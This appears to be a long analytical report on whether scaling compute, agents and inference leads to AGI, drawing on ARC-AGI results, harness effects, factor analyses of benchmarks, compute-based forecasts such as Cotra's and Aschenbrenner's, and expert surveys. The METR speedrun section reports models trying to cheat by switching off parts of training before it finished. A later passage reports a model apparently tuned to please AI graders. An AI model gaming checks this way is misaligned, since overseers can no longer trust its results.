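By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. To tell how much of the improvement over Astra came from a better model rather than a bigger budget, one would need to know what OpenAI spent on each problem, including the ones it failed to solve.

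### Thousands of agents

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Two months earlier, hundreds of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being told to, they organized themselves into teams and divided up the work. Results like these have led some people, including researchers at OpenAI, to call groups of agents a new scaling law.

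The futurist Ramez Naam disputes this in an October 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion that reviews the experiments. He finds that adding agents mostly speeds up work and does much less to make harder problems solvable.

Naam distinguishes several rates of return. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times. When returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. When they are worse than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence on large teams shows logarithmic or worse returns on hard problems. By contrast, he notes, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

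Another of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. The number of experiments therefore grew as about the 0.1 power of token use. Research compute also limits how many experiments a company can run, so this is not a clean measure of what agents can do. Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like.

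Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 support him. Understanding AI reports that performance rose most between one agent and ten, and much less beyond that. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Even the Navier–Stokes result is weak evidence that large groups of agents help. Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, because OpenAI had not paid to repeat the run with 1,000. He gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and the rest to the model itself.

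Economists describe this kind of waste with a parameter, λ, in a model where speed grows as the number of workers to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the workers halves the time. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for human teams. If that range also held for the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents would have worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years. The group finished much sooner but used 100 years of agent time, at least 16 times as much.

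Some evidence suggests that groups of agents can do things a single agent cannot. In a September 2026 paper, researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that a team finished one task that no single agent did. The advantage was largest on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. The coding company Cursor used a group of agents to build a web browser from scratch, though Lin, writing for the company in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, admits that the result "fell far short of polished software".

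There is also a theoretical case for groups. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a single model has to compromise between tasks that pull its parameters in different directions, while a system of specialists can divide the tasks among its members. In their analysis, the data a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in its problem. Halving the error takes about a million times as much data with 20 dimensions, but 32 times as much if specialists can split the problem into parts with 5 dimensions each. This assumes that the system almost always sends each task to the right specialist, and that the single model learns none of the problem's structure. Large models do learn much of that structure, so the real advantage must be smaller.

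Extra speed may still lead indirectly to better models if agents run AI experiments in parallel and the results improve the next model. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that this depends on both how much research effort is available and how much of it a field can use at once. Brown does not expect AI research to speed up anywhere near a hundredfold soon, but he does not rule out a threefold speedup.

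### What would count against scaling

In Branwen's scaling hypothesis, the quantity to scale was the size of the network. But GPT-4.5 never led the ECI despite its extra pretraining, and developers turned to scaling reinforcement learning and inference. If growth in those slows, they may turn to agents. No result could disprove the hypothesis if a new quantity can be substituted whenever scaling the old one gives disappointing results.

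Believers in scaling reply that their argument was always about compute in general. In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton named two methods for using it, search and learning. Trying many lines of reasoning is a form of search, and RL is a form of learning. *o1 a technical primer* describes inference scaling as "a new frontier of the bitter lesson". The new scaling laws show how decisions improve with more inference compute, as the original ones showed how predictions improve with more training compute.

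This argument is fair as history, since Sutton wrote his essay in 2019 and nobody broadened it later to explain away GPT-4.5. But it supports the bitter lesson, not the claim that scaling present models is enough for AGI. Researchers had to work out how to train reasoning models, and Brown calls multi-agent behavior "a very difficult thing to train". If more compute helps only after researchers find a new way to use it, AGI might still require any number of discoveries.

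Extending the scaling claim to RL and inference also makes compute a worse measure of progress. By Ord's figures, a hundredfold increase in inference improves performance as much as a 10,000-fold increase in RL, so a company's total FLOP count is of little use without knowing how the company divided it between the two.

Supporters could make the wider claim testable by setting its terms in advance. They would have to count every kind of compute, specify which methods are allowed, and choose tasks that no model has trained on. They would also have to say how much compute should be enough, since otherwise they could always respond to a failure by saying that the next tenfold increase will succeed. If performance then leveled off below the human standard no matter how developers allocated the specified amount, the claim would be false for those methods.

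The Erdős problems would allow a small version of this test. Epoch could give one model $300, $3,000 and then $30,000 per problem. The last run would cost at most about $2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. If the model still solved only about five problems while its successor solved 20 at $300 per problem, the first model would have needed something other than more inference. Someone who believes in scale could still credit the successor's larger training run, and outsiders could not check this because companies no longer disclose training compute.

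A plateau in one kind of scaling is therefore weak evidence against the wider claim. The evidence would be much stronger if total compute grew rapidly for several years, developers tried every known way of using it, and models still made no progress on new kinds of task. It would also be much stronger if a single necessary ability never improved. One candidate is long-term memory storage, on which Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at zero. If that score stayed at zero through further large increases in training, inference and the number of agents, scaling would not be sufficient for AGI under their definition, even if every other score rose.

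## Whether the gains are general

Rising benchmark scores are good evidence of progress toward AGI only if models also improve at tasks that nobody prepared them for. The best-known collection of such tasks is the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a learner acquires it. It defines intelligence as this efficiency, measured over many tasks and adjusted for the learner's prior knowledge and experience. Two people who have just passed the same driving test are about equally skilled, but if one needed 20 hours of lessons and the other 200, the first learned far more efficiently. A fair comparison also has to allow for what they already knew, since someone who had driven a tractor for ten years would need fewer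 lessons.

On this definition, a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can often raise the score by supplying more practice, which a larger training run usually includes. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

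### The grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow". The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so training on more of the internet should not help much.

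For years, larger pretraining runs did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, although scores on MMLU's exam questions roughly doubled from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. These results are therefore good evidence against using pretraining compute to measure general intelligence.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, and 88% when it used about 170 times as much inference compute. Anyone who counts reinforcement learning and inference as scale can claim this as a success for scaling. However, OpenAI had trained that version on many of the benchmark's public practice puzzles, and the improvement came with a new training method.

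ARC Prize released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and o3 scored about 3% on it that May. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54% at $30 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that that year's top systems proposed a solution, checked it and revised it until it stopped changing. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

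Outsiders cannot tell how much of that rise came from compute, because the companies do not publish how much they use. ARC Prize's public contest is more informative, since the winning programs can run offline, without the largest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

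A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. GPT-3 had about 2,300 times as many parameters. A model that small is unlikely to be good at much else, so a system can get a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2 without great scale or general ability.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the model enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but no frontier model reached 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

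The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a person. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model scores 25% if it takes 20 actions where a person takes 10, and 1% if it takes 100. Taking fewer actions than the person earns no extra credit, and calculation between actions does not count.

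Because the ratio is squared, a model that finished every level but took three times as many actions as a person would score only 11%. A modest gain in efficiency could therefore raise scores steeply. But ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, so most of the rise must have come from games that earlier models could not work out at all.

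The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the early failures. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified an action that rotated a container by its fourth step and one that poured paint by its sixth. It never inferred that copying the target picture required lining up the container and then dipping it. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on the wrong mechanics. Both models scored below 0.5%.

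The scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3" for one step of a plan. When run at the highest reasoning setting with OpenAI's preferred software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

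The median is an easier standard than the one The Decoder described at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players. But the choice of baseline cannot explain most of the rise, because as late as July models had solved only six of the 25 public games.

A more serious doubt is that the model may have practised on similar games. The action count covers only what a model does inside a game, while Chollet's definition also takes into account its prior experience. Someone who had played 10,000 similar games would pick up the next one quickly too. Opus 5 was the first model in The Decoder's comparison developed after the format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on games of the same kind. ARC Prize instead attributes the gain to better logical reasoning.

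Results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built, give some support to the practice explanation. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

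Astra was also much less efficient with money than with actions. Its 62.7% run cost $26,098, which would be $193 per game even if it covered all 135 games in the benchmark. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The effect of the harness

Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep but discards the reasoning behind each move. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by the model's developer to keep that reasoning and condense the history when it gets long.

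| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The 38.3% is OpenAI's own figure, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It is nearly five times the official score, but OpenAI's announcement is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two figures may cover different games.

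The harness affects the score more than the amount of reasoning does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. More spending did not mean a better score. In the standard harness, the run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while the run at maximum effort cost little more than half as much and scored 62.7%.

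Losing its reasoning after every move severely handicaps a model, just as a chess player would play far below her strength if she forgot her plan each time she moved and had only a notepad to help her. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can learn a new game. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions. Since Astra's parameters were the same in both harnesses, extra training compute cannot explain the 37-point difference.

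A harness can also supply the intelligence. At launch, researchers working with Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness built by hand for one known game. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that are available to all of a developer's customers and were not developed for the test.

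The contest for ARC-AGI-3 has looser rules, and its results are hard to interpret as evidence about scale. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, using software that runs offline. In June, the team led with what ARC Prize calls a small open-source language model, which played by writing and running code. This suggests that a good score does not require a frontier model. But the entrants knew which test they were preparing for, so much of the generality may have come from them rather than from their software.

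### Why low scores and perfect scores both mislead

ARC Prize designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A low score at launch therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks. It shows that there are things most people can learn and models cannot, which is enough to rule out AGI on Chollet's definition, but it doesn't show how many such things there are.

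A perfect score shows only that one set of gaps has closed. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A series like this ends when nobody can find a task that people learn easily and machines do not, though believers in scale might complain that the target keeps moving until then.

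Models have beaten each version of ARC-AGI faster than the last. Five years passed between the release of ARC-AGI-1 and the first score above 85%. ARC-AGI-2 took commercial models at most 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 took about six with the adapter. This may be because models have become better at learning or because developers have become better at preparing them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that material from widely used tests has leaked into training data. ARC Prize keeps some games secret so that models cannot memorize them, but developers can still train models on similar games.

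### One ability or many

Whether training in one field helps a model in others depends on how many dimensions intelligence has. If there is mainly one, a model that becomes brilliant at mathematics should also learn accountancy quickly. If competence consists of thousands of separate skills, developers have to train each of them, and a model with superhuman mathematical ability may still be useless at accountancy. The answer affects how much of the economy a system trained mostly on mathematics and code could take over.

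Psychologists have studied this question in people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain this pattern. Researchers can look for a similar factor in models by collecting their scores on many benchmarks and calculating how much of the variation a single number per model can account for.

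A single factor usually explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. In their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analyzed dozens of released models and found that one factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and three accounted for about 97%. But Burnell and colleagues, who compared 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023, concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling) described the scores better than one did.

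General intelligence in models would be expected to produce a strong common factor, but so could the way developers divide training between fields. Suppose that training in either mathematics or law does not improve performance in the other, and that every tenfold increase in training in a field adds 20 points to a model's score in that field. Three companies, each with ten times the budget of the one before, split their training equally between the two fields. Their models score 20, 40 and 60 in both. A single factor accounts for all of the variation in these scores, even though the two abilities are separate.

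If the richest company instead spent its whole budget on mathematics, it would double its training in that subject. Its model would gain another 6 points in mathematics but score near zero in law. The common factor would not have predicted this, because it was derived from companies that all trained for the same things. Real developers are similar in this way. By the end of 2025, four leading laboratories were reporting ARC-AGI results, so each had a reason to improve on that benchmark.

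The ECI has the same limitation. It can summarize how models do on the kinds of task developers work on, but cannot show whether they would do well on other kinds. Showing that requires a test of transfer, in which a developer trains a model in one field and tests it in another that the developer deliberately left out of training.

The release of ARC-AGI-3 accidentally provided something close to a test of whether the gains are general. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both earlier sets of grid puzzles but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games. That looks like poor transfer between tests by the same designers. Part of the drop occurred because the model lost its reasoning between moves, but OpenAI's own figure of 38.3% is still far below 90%. The scoring rules also differ, so the comparison is only rough.

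### Ten abilities scored separately

Scores for separate abilities can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. The ten-part definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues gives each ability up to 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
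| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The improvement was broad, with gains in seven of the ten abilities. This counts against the view that models improve only at mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence for the effect of scale, since some of the gains came from new features, such as sound input, which GPT-4 lacked.

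Adding the ten scores lets a model's other strengths make up for its zero in long-term memory storage, but in many jobs they wouldn't. An accountant who forgot every client overnight would lose her job even if she were quick at algebra. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the scores instead, both models would have scored zero overall.

GPT-5 is now several generations old, and Astra's games suggest that newer models would score higher on reasoning about new problems. The games are much weaker evidence about long-term memory. Astra learns the rules of a game while it plays, but its parameters don't change, and the standard harness keeps its notes for only one game. To satisfy the definition, a system would need to retain what it learned and improve over weeks of work.

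Developers and researchers have found partial substitutes for memory. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for papers in the 2026 contest with a method that keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search that record with code. The model is like an employee who cannot form memories but keeps a perfect diary. She can look up what a client told her in March if she thinks to look, but doing the same job 50 times does not make her quicker at it. For some jobs, such a record would be enough. More compute would let the model search the record faster, but would not enable it to form memories.

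Neither the ten abilities nor the ARC-AGI tests involve handling objects, so a system could get full marks on both and still be unable to fix a tap. These scores are not evidence of progress on physical work. That omission matters a great deal if AGI means doing most economically valuable work, but hardly at all if it means matching an adult's mind.

### Work that has no answer key

Skeptics attribute the uneven progress to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models improve faster at mathematics and code than at other tasks. In late 2026, thezvi's *AI #196* celebrated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. But in the same post, thezvi called AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

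The newest OpenAI model seems uneven in a similar way. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's judgment, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

The usual reply is that the lagging fields are also improving, but later. OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* summarizes, offer some support. On GDPval v2, a set of consulting, finance and design projects, the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier. On a test of legal assignments, it passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2.

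These figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check GDPval v2 because it is an internal test. The figures also come from tasks that can be graded. The legal test provides a detailed brief and a list of requirements, which makes legal work more like mathematics for the developer. Performance outside mathematics and code does seem to be improving, but the best evidence comes from tasks with grading schemes. A model may also learn to score well without doing the job better, and thezvi thinks Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders score highly.

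Ordinary paid work is a harder test because much of it comes without a list of requirements. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports the Epoch AI trial, in which even the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet the standard for an employee. But a single trial cannot show how fast models are improving. If Epoch repeats the same tasks with later models, the results will be much better evidence of whether the gains are general.

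The skeptics' explanation also has a problem, because models can struggle even where checking is easy. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone with the right hardware can check an entry by timing it. METR started several models from a highly optimized program and let each run spend up to $10,000. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Human contributors had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%, so $10,000 of their work would have yielded about 4%.

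METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and it did not test Opus 5 or anything newer. Still, the experiment suggests that a clear measure of success is not enough alone. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but he described most of them as adjustments to existing settings. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished.

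## Forecasts and expert surveys

Trials of real work show what a model can do today, but not when a later one will match people across most jobs. To put a date on AGI, many forecasters extrapolate compute. They choose an amount of training compute that should be enough, project how fast effective compute will grow, and calculate when it will reach that amount:

years to AGI = log(compute required / compute used today) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

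Suppose AGI requires 10³⁰ FLOP with present methods and the largest training run uses 10²⁷. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI is three years away. If it grows fourfold, AGI is about five years away. A forecaster who underestimated the requirement by a factor of 100,000 would be wrong by only five years at the faster rate. The method therefore tolerates large errors in the requirement, but only if some amount of compute would be enough to reach AGI.

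### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People often quote her dates as dates for AGI, which is slightly different.

Nobody knew how much compute such a system would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several reasonable answers, so she gave each a weight. Epoch AI summarizes them in a guide to her report:

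| What the compute should match | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 15 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Training a network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
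| Training a network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All brain activity since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these, because all are far too low | | 10% |

The feedback time is roughly how much experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change has helped. A model that predicts text gets feedback after one word, while someone learning to run a company may wait years. Longer feedback times require more data and therefore more compute. Cotra called the feedback time her largest source of uncertainty. The evolutionary estimate is also very rough, since it assumes about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm.

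Cotra's distribution has a median of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, roughly 100 billion times what GPT-3 used. To estimate when a developer could afford that much computation, she projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. She assumed, for example, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's GDP on a training run. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, and she gave it about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030.

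Cotra uses compute as a measure of progress when she converts FLOP into a date. In her model, the world gets closer to transformative AI whenever a larger training run becomes affordable, regardless of what AI systems can do at the time.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called Cotra's method the best available for a best guess of the date. He helped to run the foundation where Cotra then worked. In a follow-up, he conceded that the method "acts as if" developers will build AI in one particular way, which they almost certainly won't. He thought the method was better for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

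Most forecasters now consider 2052 too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains why, using a comparison by John Crox. He checked Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model in 2023, against Epoch's data. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, a 100-billion-fold increase takes about 20 years. At the faster rate it takes about 11, so a forecaster starting from GPT-3 in 2020 would arrive at 2031. (Cotra's own date was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth to slow.)

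On a log scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by 30% a year and which Epoch estimates improved threefold a year. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said she spent the least time on this part of the model.

Cotra's forecasts of spending growth and falling chip prices, the parts that concern compute itself, have held up well against data since 2020. But when Crox used Epoch's figures in Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten says this supports the method because 2030 is close to what people now expect, but the support is weak because many of those people also extrapolate compute. Nothing has yet tested Cotra's estimates of how much compute is enough.

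### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based his forecast on the GPT series rather than the brain. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) between the two models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. He therefore expected the two together to add three to six orders of magnitude between 2023 and the end of 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as giving a chatbot tools and time to think. Together, he argued, these gains would produce another jump in ability as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student, which made AGI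 by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

Cotra assumed that a certain amount of compute would be enough, while Aschenbrenner assumed that the same multiple of effective compute always produces the same jump in ability. His assumption had roughly held for two steps of the GPT series, but he couldn't check whether it would hold for a third. Comparing models to children of different ages doesn't help, because nobody can say how the gap between a student and a professional researcher compares in size with the gaps between schoolchildren of different ages.

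His estimate for training compute has held up well. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 gives about 6 × 10²⁶ in 2026, fairly close to Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos Preview. Models have also become far more capable, but much of the improvement came from reasoning at length, which he had classed as "unhobbling" and could not measure on the same scale as compute. His forecast could therefore be right about the date but wrong about how much capability each increase in compute brings.

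Aschenbrenner thought that AGI would come either this decade or much later, because spending cannot keep growing so quickly. On this view, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how fast compute is growing, so it would fall once that growth slowed.

### Whether compute can keep growing

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI looked for physical limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). They estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade:

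| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP, central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delay inside the network | 3 × 10³¹ |

Power is the tightest limit. The team expected single sites to draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, and thought a developer could get more power by spreading one training run across several regions. The data estimate counts images, video and sound as well as text. The last constraint is latency. A model processes each batch of data one layer after another, and signals take time to travel between chips, so a limited number of batches fit into a training run of a few months. Larger batches help only up to a point.

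A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would mean that training compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year since GPT-4, close to the recent trend. But the study estimated what would be feasible, not what companies would choose to pay for. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, also writing for Epoch, argued a year later that growth would slow before it reached the physical limits. Larger data centers take longer to plan and build, and Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Investors also want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next.

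Whitfill and colleagues modeled how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the growth rates of compute and the horizon are proportional, so halving the first halves the second. Their estimates imply that ten times the training compute, with no change in algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments makes it nearly eight times as long, because the experiments also produce better algorithms.

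They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the models had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown in growth delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after it begins. Suppose the growth rate halves after three years. A milestone that is two years away on the current trend still arrives on time. One that is six years away has three years' worth of progress left when growth slows, which now takes six years, so it arrives three years late.

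Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. They don't consider this decisive because they had only two families, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened toward the top. If the flattening is real, the delays would be longer. A version of the model that allows for it delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

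More seriously, the steady trend behind their rule had already broken. They assumed that horizons double every seven months, but METR's revised data suggest a doubling about every three and a half months since 2024. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. On the old trend, horizons should have reached about seven hours by the following spring, but METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Under the proportional rule, compute growth should also have roughly doubled, but there is no sign that it did.

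Their forecast may still be right about later years. If the faster growth was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, horizons could return to their older growth rate from a higher starting point, and a slowdown in compute would then delay the remaining milestones much as they calculated. They acknowledge that their model doesn't apply if AI is now speeding up research enough to make up for scarce compute.

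### What the surveys asked

Forecasts based on compute assume that scaling can produce AGI, but many researchers doubt it. In a survey published by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

The question covered all current approaches, although people often repeat the result more narrowly, as a claim that language models won't scale to AGI. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much compute counted as scaling up, and whether a language model with continual learning added would still be a current approach. The question had no deadline and did not cover whether scale measures progress or has been its main cause, so someone who credits compute with most of the gains since 2012 could consistently answer "very unlikely".

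The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality* and 31% chose embodied AI. If AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% is based on about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to answer.

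The AAAI survey's respondents were also probably more attached to older methods than the staff of a frontier laboratory would be. The survey asked what share of symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, AI would need for human-level reasoning, and about 62% said at least half. People who believe that will doubt that scaling neural networks is enough. They may be right, but they answered by March 2025, when developers had only recently begun to scale reinforcement learning.

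The AAAI survey result still counts against any claim that experts agree on the scaling hypothesis. It is much weaker evidence about whether the majority is correct, because the respondents had no resolved predictions by which to judge their accuracy. Genewein and colleagues, who work at a company that spends heavily on scaling, reported a similar consensus a year after the survey.

Larger surveys have asked about dates instead. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined median was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a much later median date, 2116, for the full automation of labor.

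Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both questions. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every job, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that respondents had no settled forecast and that the wording of the question influenced their answers. Even with the same definition of AGI, reframing a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

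The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that began in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. Its definition of AGI required a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

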